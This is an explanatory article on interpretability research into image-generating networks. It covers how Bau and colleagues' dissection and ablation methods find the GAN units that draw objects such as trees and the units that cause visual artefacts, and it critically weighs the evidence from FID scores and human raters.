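# Finding the units behind artefacts and essential objects in image-generating networks

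## How does a network build an image, and what does it mean to switch off a unit?

An image-generating network, or generator, is a neural network that turns random numbers, and sometimes a text prompt, into a picture. It consists of a stack of layers, each performing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. Training on a large collection of photographs sets the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic. Nobody chooses what the values in the middle layers stand for, and printing them out shows only long tables of numbers.

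One way to learn what these values do is to change them. Researchers run the network part of the way, overwrite some of the internal values, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the result with the picture that the same random numbers produce without the change. A tree may vanish, a smear across a wall may clear up, or almost nothing may happen.

Generated images often contain artefacts, which are visibly unrealistic regions or patterns, and researchers want to know which internal values cause them. Images also contain essential objects, which appear in nearly every training image of a scene type, such as a bed in a bedroom. Researchers want to know which values produce these objects and whether the objects disappear when those values are switched off. David Bau of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zhu and colleagues gave the first systematic answers in *GAN Dissection* (2018).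 They traced both artefacts and objects to small groups of internal values, but also found objects that they could not remove this way.

### From random numbers to a picture

Bau's group studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a generator that engineers train against a second network, the discriminator, which scores real and generated images on how real they look. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real images above generated ones, and adjusts the generator to produce images that score higher. Engineers discard the discriminator once training ends.

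They examined the Progressive GAN, which Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. Training starts with images of 4×4 pixels and repeatedly adds layers that double the resolution, so the network learns the broad layout before the fine detail. The training photographs came from *LSUN* (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015), a dataset with about a million images in each of ten scene categories. Yu and colleagues collected the images through Google image searches, paid people to label a small share, and used a classifier to label the rest. When they checked a sample of categories, about nine in ten labels were correct.

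Karras and colleagues trained a separate network for each category, at 256×256 pixels, so a bedroom generator has learned from essentially nothing but bedrooms. It takes no text prompt, only random numbers as input.

To make an image of a bedroom, the network runs once from start to finish, beginning with 512 random numbers. The first layer turns these into a 4×4 grid with 512 values in every cell. Nearly all the later layers are 3×3 convolutions, which compute each new value in a cell as a weighted sum of all the values in the 3×3 block of cells around it, using the same weights at every position. After every second layer, the network doubles the grid's width and height by copying each value into a 2×2 block, so the grid grows from 4×4 to 8×8, then 16×16, and so on up to 256×256. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, count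 15 convolutional layers in the networks they analysed. The last layer combines the values at each position into three numbers, the red, green and blue values of a pixel.

The fourth layer, called layer4, produces an 8×8 grid with 512 values in each cell, or 32,768 numbers in all. These numbers form a stack of 512 grids, one for each unit. A unit is one channel of a layer, and its value at each position is called its activation. The grid of activations a unit produces for one image is its featuremap, but researchers also use that word for the full stack of grids in a layer. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, so each cell of layer4 corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels, although later convolutions spread the cell's influence some way beyond that patch.

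Enlarging a unit's featuremap and laying it over the finished picture sometimes shows that the high activations fall just where a certain kind of object stands. On the web page that accompanies the 2018 paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) show four such units from layer4 of a network that generates images of churches. Unit 365 has high activations over trees, unit 43 over domes, unit 14 over grass and unit 276 over towers.

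Unit 365 is not a tree detector, because it activates before the generator has produced an image. The term would be fair in a classifier, a network that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, because there the unit responds to an existing photograph. Bau and colleagues make this point in the 2020 paper with a unit from a kitchen generator, which activates where lamp shades will be before there is any image in which to detect them. The later layers then use its activation to compute the picture.

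A unit could have high values wherever a lamp shade appears in the image and still contribute very little to producing it, if other units are also high in those places and are mostly responsible for it. Observing these values doesn't show how much each unit contributes, so researchers also overwrite them.

### Forcing units off and on

A little notation makes the operation exact. Call the random input z, the full set of activations at the chosen layer r, and the finished image x. The generator then splits into two parts. The layers up to the chosen one compute r from z, and the remaining layers compute the image from r:

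x = f(r)

The remaining layers receive only r, so if the picture contains a tree, r must contain the information needed to produce it. As Bau and colleagues observe in the 2018 paper, the open question is what form this information takes. A few units might encode the tree while the rest have no effect on it, or the tree might depend on a faint pattern across all 512 units.

To test this by ablation, the researcher picks a set of units and a set of positions, replaces those entries of r with 0, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs f on the result. Ablating 20 units of layer4 at all 64 positions overwrites 1,280 of the 32,768 numbers. Insertion works the same way, with a constant k in place of 0. In the 2018 experiments, k has a separate value for each unit and depends on the object. To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set each chosen unit to its average activation at places where doors appear.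 They often choose a single cell of the grid for an insertion, because they want the door in one particular spot.

Switching off a unit does not change the network's weights, and there is no retraining afterwards. The random input also stays the same, so the comparison is between two versions of one picture.

"Switching off", or ablating, a unit means holding its activation constant at 0. The name is slightly loose because 0 is not the lowest value an activation can take. The Progressive GAN passes its activations through a function that shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size instead of cutting them to zero, so activations can be negative as well as positive.

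### Measuring what changed

Anyone can see that a tree has disappeared by comparing two pictures, but researchers need an automatic measure to tell how often this happens over thousands of pictures, or whether the pictures have become more realistic.

For realism the usual choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a classifier that others had already trained on photographs of everyday objects, and the researcher keeps the values from a layer near its end, which describe what is in the picture better than raw pixels do. For each set one computes the mean m of these values and their covariance C, which records how they vary together. With subscripts g for generated and w for real-world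 images, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the distance is

d² = ‖m_g − m_w‖² + Tr(C_g + C_w − 2(C_g C_w)^½)

Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero, and lower is better. Heusel and colleagues checked that adding more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces steadily raises the score. The face generator of Karras and colleagues, for example, scored 7.30. FID has two limits that matter for ablation. It measures a whole set, so it can't identify which images are bad, and scores are comparable only when they use the same reference photographs and number of images.

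To measure how an ablation affects objects, researchers use a separate segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image with an object class. They can measure the loss of trees, for example, by counting the pixels labelled "tree" before and after the ablation. Bau's group used a network from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The paper's dataset contains 57,095 labelled images covering 335 object classes, along with object parts and materials. The standard test of a segmentation network is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the network marks 100 pixels as window, the true window also has 100 pixels, and 50 of them overlap, the IoU is 50/150, or one third.

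The tool is far from perfect by this test, with a mean IoU on objects of 23.4%, according to Bau and colleagues in the 2020 paper. The figure sounds worse than it is, because the average gives a rare class as much weight as walls or sky. One older network in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues labelled 71% of pixels correctly but had a mean IoU of only 29%. A more awkward problem is that segmentation networks learn from real photographs and can go wrong on badly distorted pictures. When Bau and colleagues used an older and cruder bedroom generator, the segmentation network applied labels such as "sky" and "building" to parts of what should have been bedrooms.

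### Diffusion models

Most leading image generators since GANs have been diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. The review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) says they train more stably than GANs and soon overtook them in quality and diversity. *Contrastive Parameter Disentanglement for Multi-modal Remote Sensing Image Generation* (2026) calls them the dominant approach to making images from text.

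One exception is OpenAI's GPT Image, which is autoregressive according to *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark of text-to-image systems. It produces an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before. Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generator for anyone to classify it. *LogicVal* lists FLUX.1-dev under flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns which direction to move in to get from noise to an image.

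*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) described the method that made diffusion competitive. In training, one mixes a random amount of noise into a photograph and adjusts the network until it predicts the noise well. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and reached a quality similar to the Progressive GAN's on LSUN scenes. The same network, with the same weights, runs at every step and receives the step number as an extra input.

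That network comes in two main forms. The older is the U-Net, which *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced for labelling biomedical images. It is a convolutional network whose first half shrinks the grid to gather context and whose second half expands it to recover exact positions. Direct links carry information from the first half to the second. Units and featuremaps mean the same here as in a GAN.

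The newer form is the diffusion transformer. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced it and showed that diffusion works at least as well without the U-Net. Like nearly all large image generators today, it works on a compressed version of the image. For example, a 256×256 image becomes a 32×32 grid with four values per cell (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The network cuts this grid into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token using information from the others, however far apart they are in the picture. A unit is one entry in that list, taken across all the tokens. Because every image token keeps its place in the grid, a unit's values still form a feature map. Some recent models, such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, also have tokens for the words of the prompt,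 which have no place in the picture.

A GAN's unit produces one feature map per image, but a diffusion model's unit produces a new one at every step, so ablating units in a diffusion model means choosing the steps as well as the units and positions. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) set their chosen channels to zero at every layer and every step. Ablating a unit at a single early step is a much milder intervention, because the network keeps reworking the image in all the later steps with the unit active again.

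## How do researchers find the units that draw a given object?

Layer4 has 512 units, and researchers can't tell from the weights which ones matter for trees. In their 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues search for these units in two stages, which they call dissection and intervention. In dissection, they compare each unit's feature map with the positions of trees in the generated images to list candidates. In intervention, they force sets of units off and on and measure how much the trees shrink or spread.

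### Matching units to objects

Researchers first used dissection on classifiers. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) describes how they ran more than 60,000 photographs through a classifier and compared each unit's activations with outlines people had drawn around over 1,000 visual concepts. A generator makes new pictures that nobody has labelled, so a segmentation network has to supply the outlines.

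Take one unit and one class, say trees. The generator makes a picture, and the researcher enlarges the unit's 8×8 featuremap to 256×256, so that every pixel has an activation. The pixels whose activation exceeds a threshold t form the unit's mask, and the pixels that the segmentation network labels "tree" form another. The score is the IoU of the two masks, with both areas averaged over many pictures:

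IoU(u, c) = E|(r_u↑ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r_u↑ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here r_u↑ is the enlarged featuremap of unit u, s_c(x) is the segmentation mask for class c in picture x, |·| counts pixels, and E is the mean over random inputs. The sign ∧ gives the pixels in both masks (the intersection), and ∨ gives the pixels in at least one (the union). If the unit's mask has 120 pixels, the tree mask has 100, and they share 60, the union has 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 pixels and the IoU is 60/160 = 0.375. Being active in a picture without trees lowers a unit's score, because its mask adds to the union but not to the intersection.

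If the threshold t is too low, the mask covers almost everything, and if it is too high, only a few specks remain. Bau and colleagues choose the t that maximises the ratio I/H. The mutual information I is the number of bits that can be learned about one mask at a given pixel from the other, and the joint entropy H is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 when the masks are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

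Suppose the picture in the example has 400 pixels. H is then 1.60 bits and I is 0.10 bits, so the ratio is 0.06. If a higher threshold shrinks the unit's mask to 70 pixels, 55 of them on trees, the ratio rises to 0.16 and the IoU to 55/115, or 0.48. The higher threshold is therefore the better choice under the rule. The researchers tune t on a separate set of pictures, so the tuning doesn't inflate the final score.

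In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues switched to a simpler rule, under which each unit's mask is the top 1% of its activations, whatever the class. This makes scores from the two papers hard to compare, because a unit can score low under the 2020 rule even when its whole mask lies on the object. For example, if trees fill 10% of all pixels, a mask that covers 1% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.1.

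Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a small example that shows why measures simpler than IoU fail. A unit is active on pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One simple measure is the share of the pictures activating the unit that fit a label. "Pet" then scores 100%, but so does "animal", which is too broad. Another is the share of the pictures fitting a label that activate the unit. "Dog" and "cat" then score 100%, although both are too narrow. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat".

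They then tested 18 measures by removing half of a concept's labels at random, or by adding spurious ones, and checking whether the score fell as it should. Only five passed both checks, including IoU. The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, not a guarantee that a measure is reliable.

To label a unit, the researchers score it against every class and choose the class with the highest IoU. In the 2018 comparison of scene types, a match counts if the IoU exceeds 0.05 and the two masks agree on more than 75% of pixels. A random mask can meet both thresholds when the class is large. If the class covers a tenth of the picture and a random mask also covers a tenth, they overlap on 1% of the picture and together cover 19%, for an IoU of 0.053. They also agree on 82% of the pixels. If the class and the mask each cover only 1%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.005, so a score of 0.05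 is much stronger evidence of a match.

Some evidence suggests that such labels aren't mostly luck, though it comes from a classifier. Bau found that the units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, matched 72 different concepts with an IoU above 0.04. When Bau replaced the units with random mixtures of them, which carry exactly the same information, the mixtures matched only 18 concepts.

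### What the units match

One of the best matches in the 2018 paper is unit 65 in layer3 of a generator trained on dining rooms. Its mask matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, measured over 1,000 pictures. If the mask and the tables had equal areas, about half of each would overlap the other. The fit is rough, but a grid of 8×8 cells is too coarse to follow the edge of a table. The tables vary in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter. Bau and colleagues found nothing that the matched regions had in common except being tables, so they take the unit to represent tables rather than a colour or texture.

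Tables don't depend on that unit alone. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In layer4 of a living-room generator, 65 units match sofas. The best-known of them has an IoU of 0.29.

The objects that units match also depend on the training photographs. A generator trained on kitchens has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and one trained on conference rooms has separate units for a person's head and body. These networks received no object labels during training.

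Object units are concentrated in the middle of the network. Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of a living-room generator. Hardly any units in layer 1 matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, with the greatest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

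The 2020 paper reports a similar pattern for a kitchen generator. The peak is at layer5, where Bau and colleagues count 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. In the classifier they also studied, object units were most common in the last convolutional layers. The difference makes sense because a classifier's output describes the whole scene, whereas a generator's output is pixels, so its last layers have to produce surfaces and edges.

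Object units also become more common as a generator gets better. Bau and colleagues dissected a bedroom generator at several points in its training and found that the number of layer4 units that matched objects grew over time, as did their average IoU. They also compared versions of the Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images made the pictures more realistic and raised the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%.

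### Measuring cause

A high IoU doesn't settle whether a set of units U produces the trees, so Bau and colleagues generate each picture twice more, once with U inserted (forced on) and once with U ablated (forced off). The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the class appears:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

E averages over random inputs and over positions in the picture. Suppose trees fill 10% of the pixels in ordinary church pictures, 16% with the set of units forced on and 4% with it forced off. The difference is 12 percentage points. To compare common classes with rare ones, the researchers divide this difference by the ordinary share of 10%, which gives 1.2. Doors would also score 1.2 if they filled 1% of the pixels ordinarily, 1.5% with their units forced on and 0.3% with them forced off.

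A single score that combines the effects of forcing units on and forcing them off can mislead. If trees filled 22% of the pixels with another set of units forced on and 10% with it forced off, that set would also score 1.2, even though switching it off removes no trees. Anyone interested in removal needs to look at the effect of ablation separately. In their removal experiments, Bau and colleagues report the share of an object's pixels that disappears.

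Choosing the set of units is the hard part. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, which is too many to try. Testing the 512 units one at a time would be quick but unreliable, because two units may each be able to produce a tree without the other. Switching off either one then changes little, so both look unimportant.

Bau and colleagues avoid this problem by letting units be partly on or partly off. Each unit gets a weight α between 0 and 1. Ablation changes the unit's activation r to (1 − α)r, and insertion changes it to αk + (1 − α)r, where k is the high value for that unit and class. For a unit with r = 3, k = 10 and α = 0.25, ablation gives 2.25 and insertion gives 2.5 + 2.25 = 4.75. A weight of 1 gives the full intervention, and a weight of 0 leaves the unit unchanged.

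Because the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together, a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the loss

L(α) = −δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The term ‖α‖₂ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. It penalises large interventions, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Suppose λ is 0.2 and one unit at full weight has an effect of 0.9. The loss is −0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.70. Adding a second unit at full weight raises the length to 1.41. If the effect rises only to 0.95, the loss is −0.95 + 0.28 = −0.67, which is worse, so the second unit isn't worth including. If the effect rises to 1.1, the loss falls to −0.82, so the second unit is worth including.

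The search starts from the results of dissection. Each unit's initial weight is its IoU for the class divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so units with IoUs of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03 start at 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Researchers also choose which positions to sample, because most positions in a church picture could never hold a door and so give no information about which units draw doors. Half of the sampled positions already contain the object. The other half don't, but would if every unit in the layer were set to k.

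At the end, the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights and set all other weights to zero. They fix the number at 20 to compare objects and generators on equal terms, not because they found that an object needs 20 units.

The researchers used sets of units chosen this way to remove most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but the tables and chairs mostly stayed.

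### Taking the trees out of church pictures

In the best-documented removal, from the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees, without searching for causal weights. Setting the top 20 units to zero at every position reduced the number of tree pixels in 10,000 random pictures by 53.3%. The pictures had fewer and smaller trees, looked about as realistic as before, and kept their buildings.

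This is a fairly demanding test because the researchers ranked units by IoU, which picks those that are active where trees stand, and didn't check beforehand that removing them would remove trees. Switching off the top 20 still removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and a different set of 20 might remove more. Switching off larger sets did remove more, so the generator also draws trees with units outside these 20, which make up 4% of the layer.

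Where the removed trees had covered part of a church, the new pictures showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed more of the building than the original picture displayed, and that suppressing the tree revealed it. They take this as strong evidence that the network has a structured model of the scene, beyond "a flat summarization of visible pixel patterns". In the 2021 thesis, Bau adds that the model seems to process trees and buildings as separate objects. Bau is especially surprised that the network represents hidden parts of buildings, since its training rewarded it only for matching visible pixels.

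The walls behind the trees are evidence against the idea that a GAN simply memorises pictures and reproduces them, because a memorised photograph would contain nothing behind its trees. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues contrast this kind of memorisation with composing a scene out of objects.

But the wall may not have been there before the ablation. The layers after layer4 drew a tree at that spot in the original run, and drew the wall and its windows only when they ran again on the altered activations. Layer4 may already have held a description of the hidden wall. Or it may have held little there besides the tree, and the later layers extended the visible building into the gap because church photographs usually look like that.

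GANs can fill gaps in a picture. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) paired a fixed generator with an encoder, a network trained to find the input from which the generator will reproduce a given picture. When part of the picture was masked, the pair filled it with realistic content that suited the rest, and exposing a different part of the same picture could change what was filled in. This does not explain the church walls, because the encoder produces a new input for the whole generator, so every layer helps fill the gap. In the tree experiment, only the layers after layer4 could respond to the change.

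The network's design suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Ten 3×3 convolutions follow layer4, two at each resolution from 16×16 to 256×256. Together they can carry information sideways by up to 2 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 62 pixels, or about two cells of layer4. The later layers could therefore continue a wall behind a narrow tree from what stands on either side, but not in the middle of a tree that fills five cells in each direction. If a wall appeared there and lined up with the rest of the church, it would have to come from what the other 492 units held in the tree's own cells, which is the explanation Bau and colleagues propose. Before switching off the tree units, researchers could also check whether units that match buildings are active in the tree's cells.

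For now, the safer conclusion is that the generator can draw the trees and the building largely separately. It is not known whether the generator had already computed the hidden wall.

### Do the labels hold up?

All of these results depend on a segmentation network, both to choose the units and to count the pixels that disappear. In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues checked the network's labels against people's for one layer (layer4) of a living-room generator. They showed paid workers the pictures that activated each unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and asked them to label the unit in one or two words. They collected five to nine answers for each of the 512 units.

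For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". Dissection produced a confident label, with an IoU above 0.05, for 154 of the 201. That label matched the human one for 104 units, and most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". Other workers then judged whether the labels fitted. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels and all 201 of the human ones.

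When people agree on what a unit shows and dissection is confident, they nearly always accept dissection's label. The check leaves out the other 311 units, for which no word appeared in half of the answers.

The raters rejected five labels after seeing only the 20 pictures with the highest activations, while dissection used 1,000. For one unit, the top pictures mostly highlighted sofas, so people called it a sofa unit. Over the larger sample it was active mostly on ceilings, and dissection labelled it "ceiling". The larger sample is the better guide for someone planning to switch the unit off in every picture, so the raters were arguably wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that people who see only the strongest examples can't detect a label that is too broad, since "animal" fits every picture that activates a pet unit. The 149 labels the raters approved may therefore include some that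 are too broad.

Dissection gave no confident label to the remaining 47 units on which people agreed. Some of these units respond to things the segmentation network has no class for, so no threshold could produce the right label. Unit 11, for example, is consistently active on white letterbox stripes along the top and bottom of the picture, which people recognise at once.

Newer segmentation networks accept any list of words instead of a fixed set of classes. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used one to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and looked for the combination of concepts, such as "white cats or dogs", that best matched each range. The average IoU was 0.212 in the lowest range and 0.079 in the highest, compared with 0.219 and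 0.070 using outlines drawn by people. They worked with classifiers, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on generated pictures. The user also has to think of including a concept such as "letterbox stripes", although the method allows words to be added after seeing the results.

A longer list of words doesn't help when a generator draws distorted pictures, as the older bedroom generator does. Bau and colleagues removed many of that generator's false labels by leaving out every unit whose most strongly activating pictures had an FID of 55 or more. The right cut-off depends on the kind of scene.

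That filter keeps the object labels reliable by discarding the units that someone looking for artefacts would want to find. The list of classes has no entry for a smear or a warped wall, and the segmentation network is least reliable on such regions. Bau and colleagues therefore had to identify the artefact units by looking at the pictures.

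## Which units produced artefacts in the first experiment, and did switching them off help?

In the 2018 experiment, Bau and colleagues looked for artefact units in layer4 of the Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms. For each of the 512 units, they took the ten pictures that activated it most from a sample of 1,000 generated pictures. They flagged the unit if those ten showed noticeable artefacts.

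Finding 20 units this way typically takes about ten minutes. Reviewing all 512 units in that time leaves little more than a second for each, so a person will mainly catch defects that are obvious and recur across the ten pictures. Bau and colleagues give no written rule for what counts as noticeable and don't report whether a second person would flag the same units.

They then switched off the 20 flagged units. The artefacts disappear in their example pictures. They report that the clean parts stay the same, but give no measurement of how much those parts changed.

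The FID, where lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. When they switched off 20 randomly chosen units instead, it was 43.17.

They also asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose the more realistic of two versions of a picture. Across 1,000 pictures per method and 20,000 judgements, raters preferred the version without the flagged units 72.4% of the time. When random units were switched off instead, they preferred the edited version 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would give. With 1,000 pictures, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about 3 percentage points, so it doesn't explain the preference for switching off the flagged units.

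It is harder to tell how many pictures improved. A share of 72.4% could mean that 72% of the pictures improved and 28% got worse. It could also mean that 45% clearly improved and the other 55% looked the same, if raters guess when they see no difference. Someone who wants to leave these units off permanently would need to know which is true.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different figures without explaining the discrepancy. The FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and raters prefer the altered pictures 79.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% for random units. The FID falls by 39% in this version and by 37% in the other, so the size of the effect is similar despite the different starting points.

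### Only the bad pictures count

Bau and colleagues computed these FIDs by comparing 50,000 real photographs with 10,000 generated pictures that they chose because the flagged units were highly active in them. The fall from 43.16 to 27.14 therefore measures how well the ablation repairs bad pictures, not how it affects the generator's ordinary output.

The gain over all output is probably much smaller. Suppose one picture in twenty is this bad and the other nineteen match real photographs perfectly. If the classifier's values follow normal distributions, as the FID formula assumes, the bad pictures can add at most a twentieth of 43.16, or about 2.2 points, to the FID of the whole output. Repairing them lowers that limit to about 1.4.

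This estimate also assumes that the ablation does no harm to the other nineteen pictures. The published figures can't confirm this, because Bau and colleagues give no FID for unselected pictures. They flagged a unit by looking at its top ten pictures out of 1,000, and it may do something useful in many of the other 990. For example, if a flagged bedroom unit also helps to draw curtains, switching it off everywhere damages the curtains too. The top pictures can also mislead, as they did with the living-room "sofa" unit that was active mostly on ceilings.

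For the same reason, the figures can't support the paper's remark that this simple change "beats state-of-the-art GANs models". Testing that claim would require scoring the altered generator and the competing models on ordinary output. Bau and colleagues say elsewhere that their method is not designed to compare the quality of different GANs.

Choosing pictures by their activations can also raise the FID because pictures that strongly activate the same units are likely to resemble one another. The FID increases when a set's average or spread differs from that of the photographs, even if every picture is flawless. Part of the 43.16 may therefore come from this similarity. Zeroing the units could reduce that part as well, by removing whatever the pictures had in common.

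The raters compared two versions of the same picture, so their preference can't be explained by the pictures becoming more alike. Their judgements are therefore better evidence than the FID that the pictures became more realistic. But the raters were asked only which version looked more real, so their judgements don't show that the altered picture kept everything worth keeping.

### What the random units rule out

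The effect of switching off units depends on which ones are chosen. Zeroing 20 random units changed neither the FID nor the raters' choices. A random set of 20 contains on average only 0.8 of the flagged units, so this is close to a pure test of ablation itself. The result rules out the possibility that zeroing any 20 units would improve the FID and appeal to raters by making pictures smoother or simpler.

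The comparison is still not quite fair. Bau and colleagues chose the pictures for their high activations on the flagged units, so zeroing those units removes unusually large values, while zeroing random units mostly removes ordinary ones. Part of the difference between 27.14 and 43.17 could therefore come from the size of the change, regardless of what the units represent.

A stricter control would zero 20 unflagged units in the pictures that activate them most. If the FID fell there too, some of the improvement from zeroing the flagged units would come from undoing extreme activations. If it stayed the same or rose, the case for special artefact units would be much stronger.

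The control also doesn't show where the fault begins. Layer4 computes its activations from the output of layer3, so a flagged unit may only pass on an error from an earlier layer. Alternatively, its activation may be reasonable and later layers may turn it into a smear. Zeroing the unit would clear up the picture in either case, so the distinction matters little for improving pictures, though it does matter for explaining why the network makes the mistake.

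Bau and colleagues write on the project's web page that specific sets of units can trigger these mistakes. Ablation supports a slightly weaker claim, that the artefacts in these pictures depend on the units. Testing whether the units trigger artefacts would require forcing them on in clean pictures and checking whether artefacts appear. They ran this kind of test for doors in church pictures, but they report none for artefacts.

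### Scoring each unit by its FID

Sorting units by hand is quick for one layer but must be repeated for every new layer and generator, so Bau and colleagues also tried an automatic method. It generates 200,000 pictures, selects the 10,000 (5%) that activate each unit most, and computes the FID between those and 50,000 real photographs. The higher a unit's FID, the less its selected pictures, as a group, look like photographs. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) later used this method as the baseline for its own detector.

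Most units score well and a few stand out as bad. Of the 20 worst, ten were among the 20 that Bau and colleagues had flagged by hand. Two random lists of 20 units out of 512 would share fewer than one unit on average, and the chance of sharing ten or more is about one in ten billion.

So the score captures much of what people see as artefacts. The agreement doesn't add evidence that the units cause them, because both methods rate a unit by the pictures that activate it most. A unit that was active whenever a picture went wrong would rate badly on both, even if it didn't cause the fault.

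In the 2021 thesis, Bau gives the scores of three units. Unit 231 has the worst score in the layer, 46.29, and Bau and colleagues had flagged it by hand. Unit 224 has the worst score of the units they had not flagged, 30.80, so every unit with a higher score was on the list they made by eye. They had also flagged unit 435, which scores only 13.35.

The FID probably missed unit 435 because it describes whole pictures. A small defect in one corner is obvious to a person but may hardly change the values that the classifier computes for the whole bedroom. The score can also wrongly flag a unit that is active in an unusual but well-drawn kind of room, because pictures of that room are unlike the average photograph and would give the unit a high FID. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that each unit's 10,000 pictures are a skewed sample.

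In the older bedroom generator, whose images the segmentation network mislabelled, Bau reports one unit with a score of 63.8 and another, which the network had labelled "swimming pool", with a score of 58.3. Both scores are worse than any in layer4 of the Progressive GAN. The cut-off of 55 that removed many false labels from the older generator would not remove any units from layer4.

Bau and colleagues then switched off the 20 units with the worst scores, and also all 30 units that were on either list:

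| Units set to zero | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 units flagged by hand | 27.14 |
| 20 units with the worst scores | 27.6 |
| All 30 units on either list | 26.1 |

The automatic list does almost as well as the hand-made one, although half of its units are different. It has an advantage because its units were chosen with the same measure used to score the result. The shared starting score suggests that all the rows use the same pictures, the ones that strongly activate the hand-flagged units. If so, the hand-made list has an advantage too.

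The ten units on both lists also seem to produce most of the improvement in the table. Switching off all 30 units lowers the FID by 17.1 points. Adding the ten units found only by the score to the hand-made list contributes just 1.0 of those points, and adding the ten found only by hand to the automatic list contributes 1.5. If the effects add up, the ten shared units account for the rest, about 85% of the improvement.

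The effects of switching off different units on the FID may not be additive, though. The ten units found only by hand and the ten found only by the score might draw the same artefacts. If so, switching off both groups would improve the FID little more than switching off one. Switching off only the ten shared units would settle this, but Bau and colleagues don't report that test.

With all 30 units off, the FID is still 26.1, nearly twice the 13.35 of the unrepaired pictures that most activate unit 435. Some of the remaining distance may come from artefacts that other units or layers produce, and some may arise because pictures chosen for their activations resemble one another.

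## Can artefact units be found without looking at them one by one?

Sorting the units of a single layer by eye takes about ten minutes, and the automatic score that Bau and colleagues tried can miss small defects. In 2021 and 2022, Jaesik Choi's group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published three other automatic methods for finding the sources of artefacts. The first looks for units that are active where a picture is defective, the second for activations that only a narrow range of random inputs produces, and the third for activations that occur in few pictures. All three were designed for GANs. The group has since moved on to diffusion models. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct activations that change abruptly in the early steps.

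### Matching units to a map of the defect

The per-unit FID can also flag harmless units. Tousi and colleagues give an example from layer 6 of the Progressive GAN's church generator, which has a 16×16 grid. Unit 134 has the fifth-worst FID of the layer's 512 units, yet the pictures that activate it most look natural. The discriminator's scores don't reliably identify defective pictures either, because they overlap heavily with its scores for good ones.

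Tousi and colleagues therefore returned to dissection, but because a segmentation network can't label artefacts, they took the outlines from another source. They labelled 2,000 generated pictures by hand as "normal" or "artefact", following written criteria. A church picture is an artefact if, for example, the building is transparent or the roof merges into a wall, and a bedroom picture is one if, for example, it has no bed. By these criteria, 17% of the church pictures, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms are artefacts.

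They then trained a classifier to tell artefact pictures, normal pictures and real photographs apart. It consists of a ready-made image network with fixed weights and a new final layer, which is the only part they trained. An explanation technique called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the "artefact" score. This heatmap serves as the defect mask M, so nobody has to outline defects by hand.

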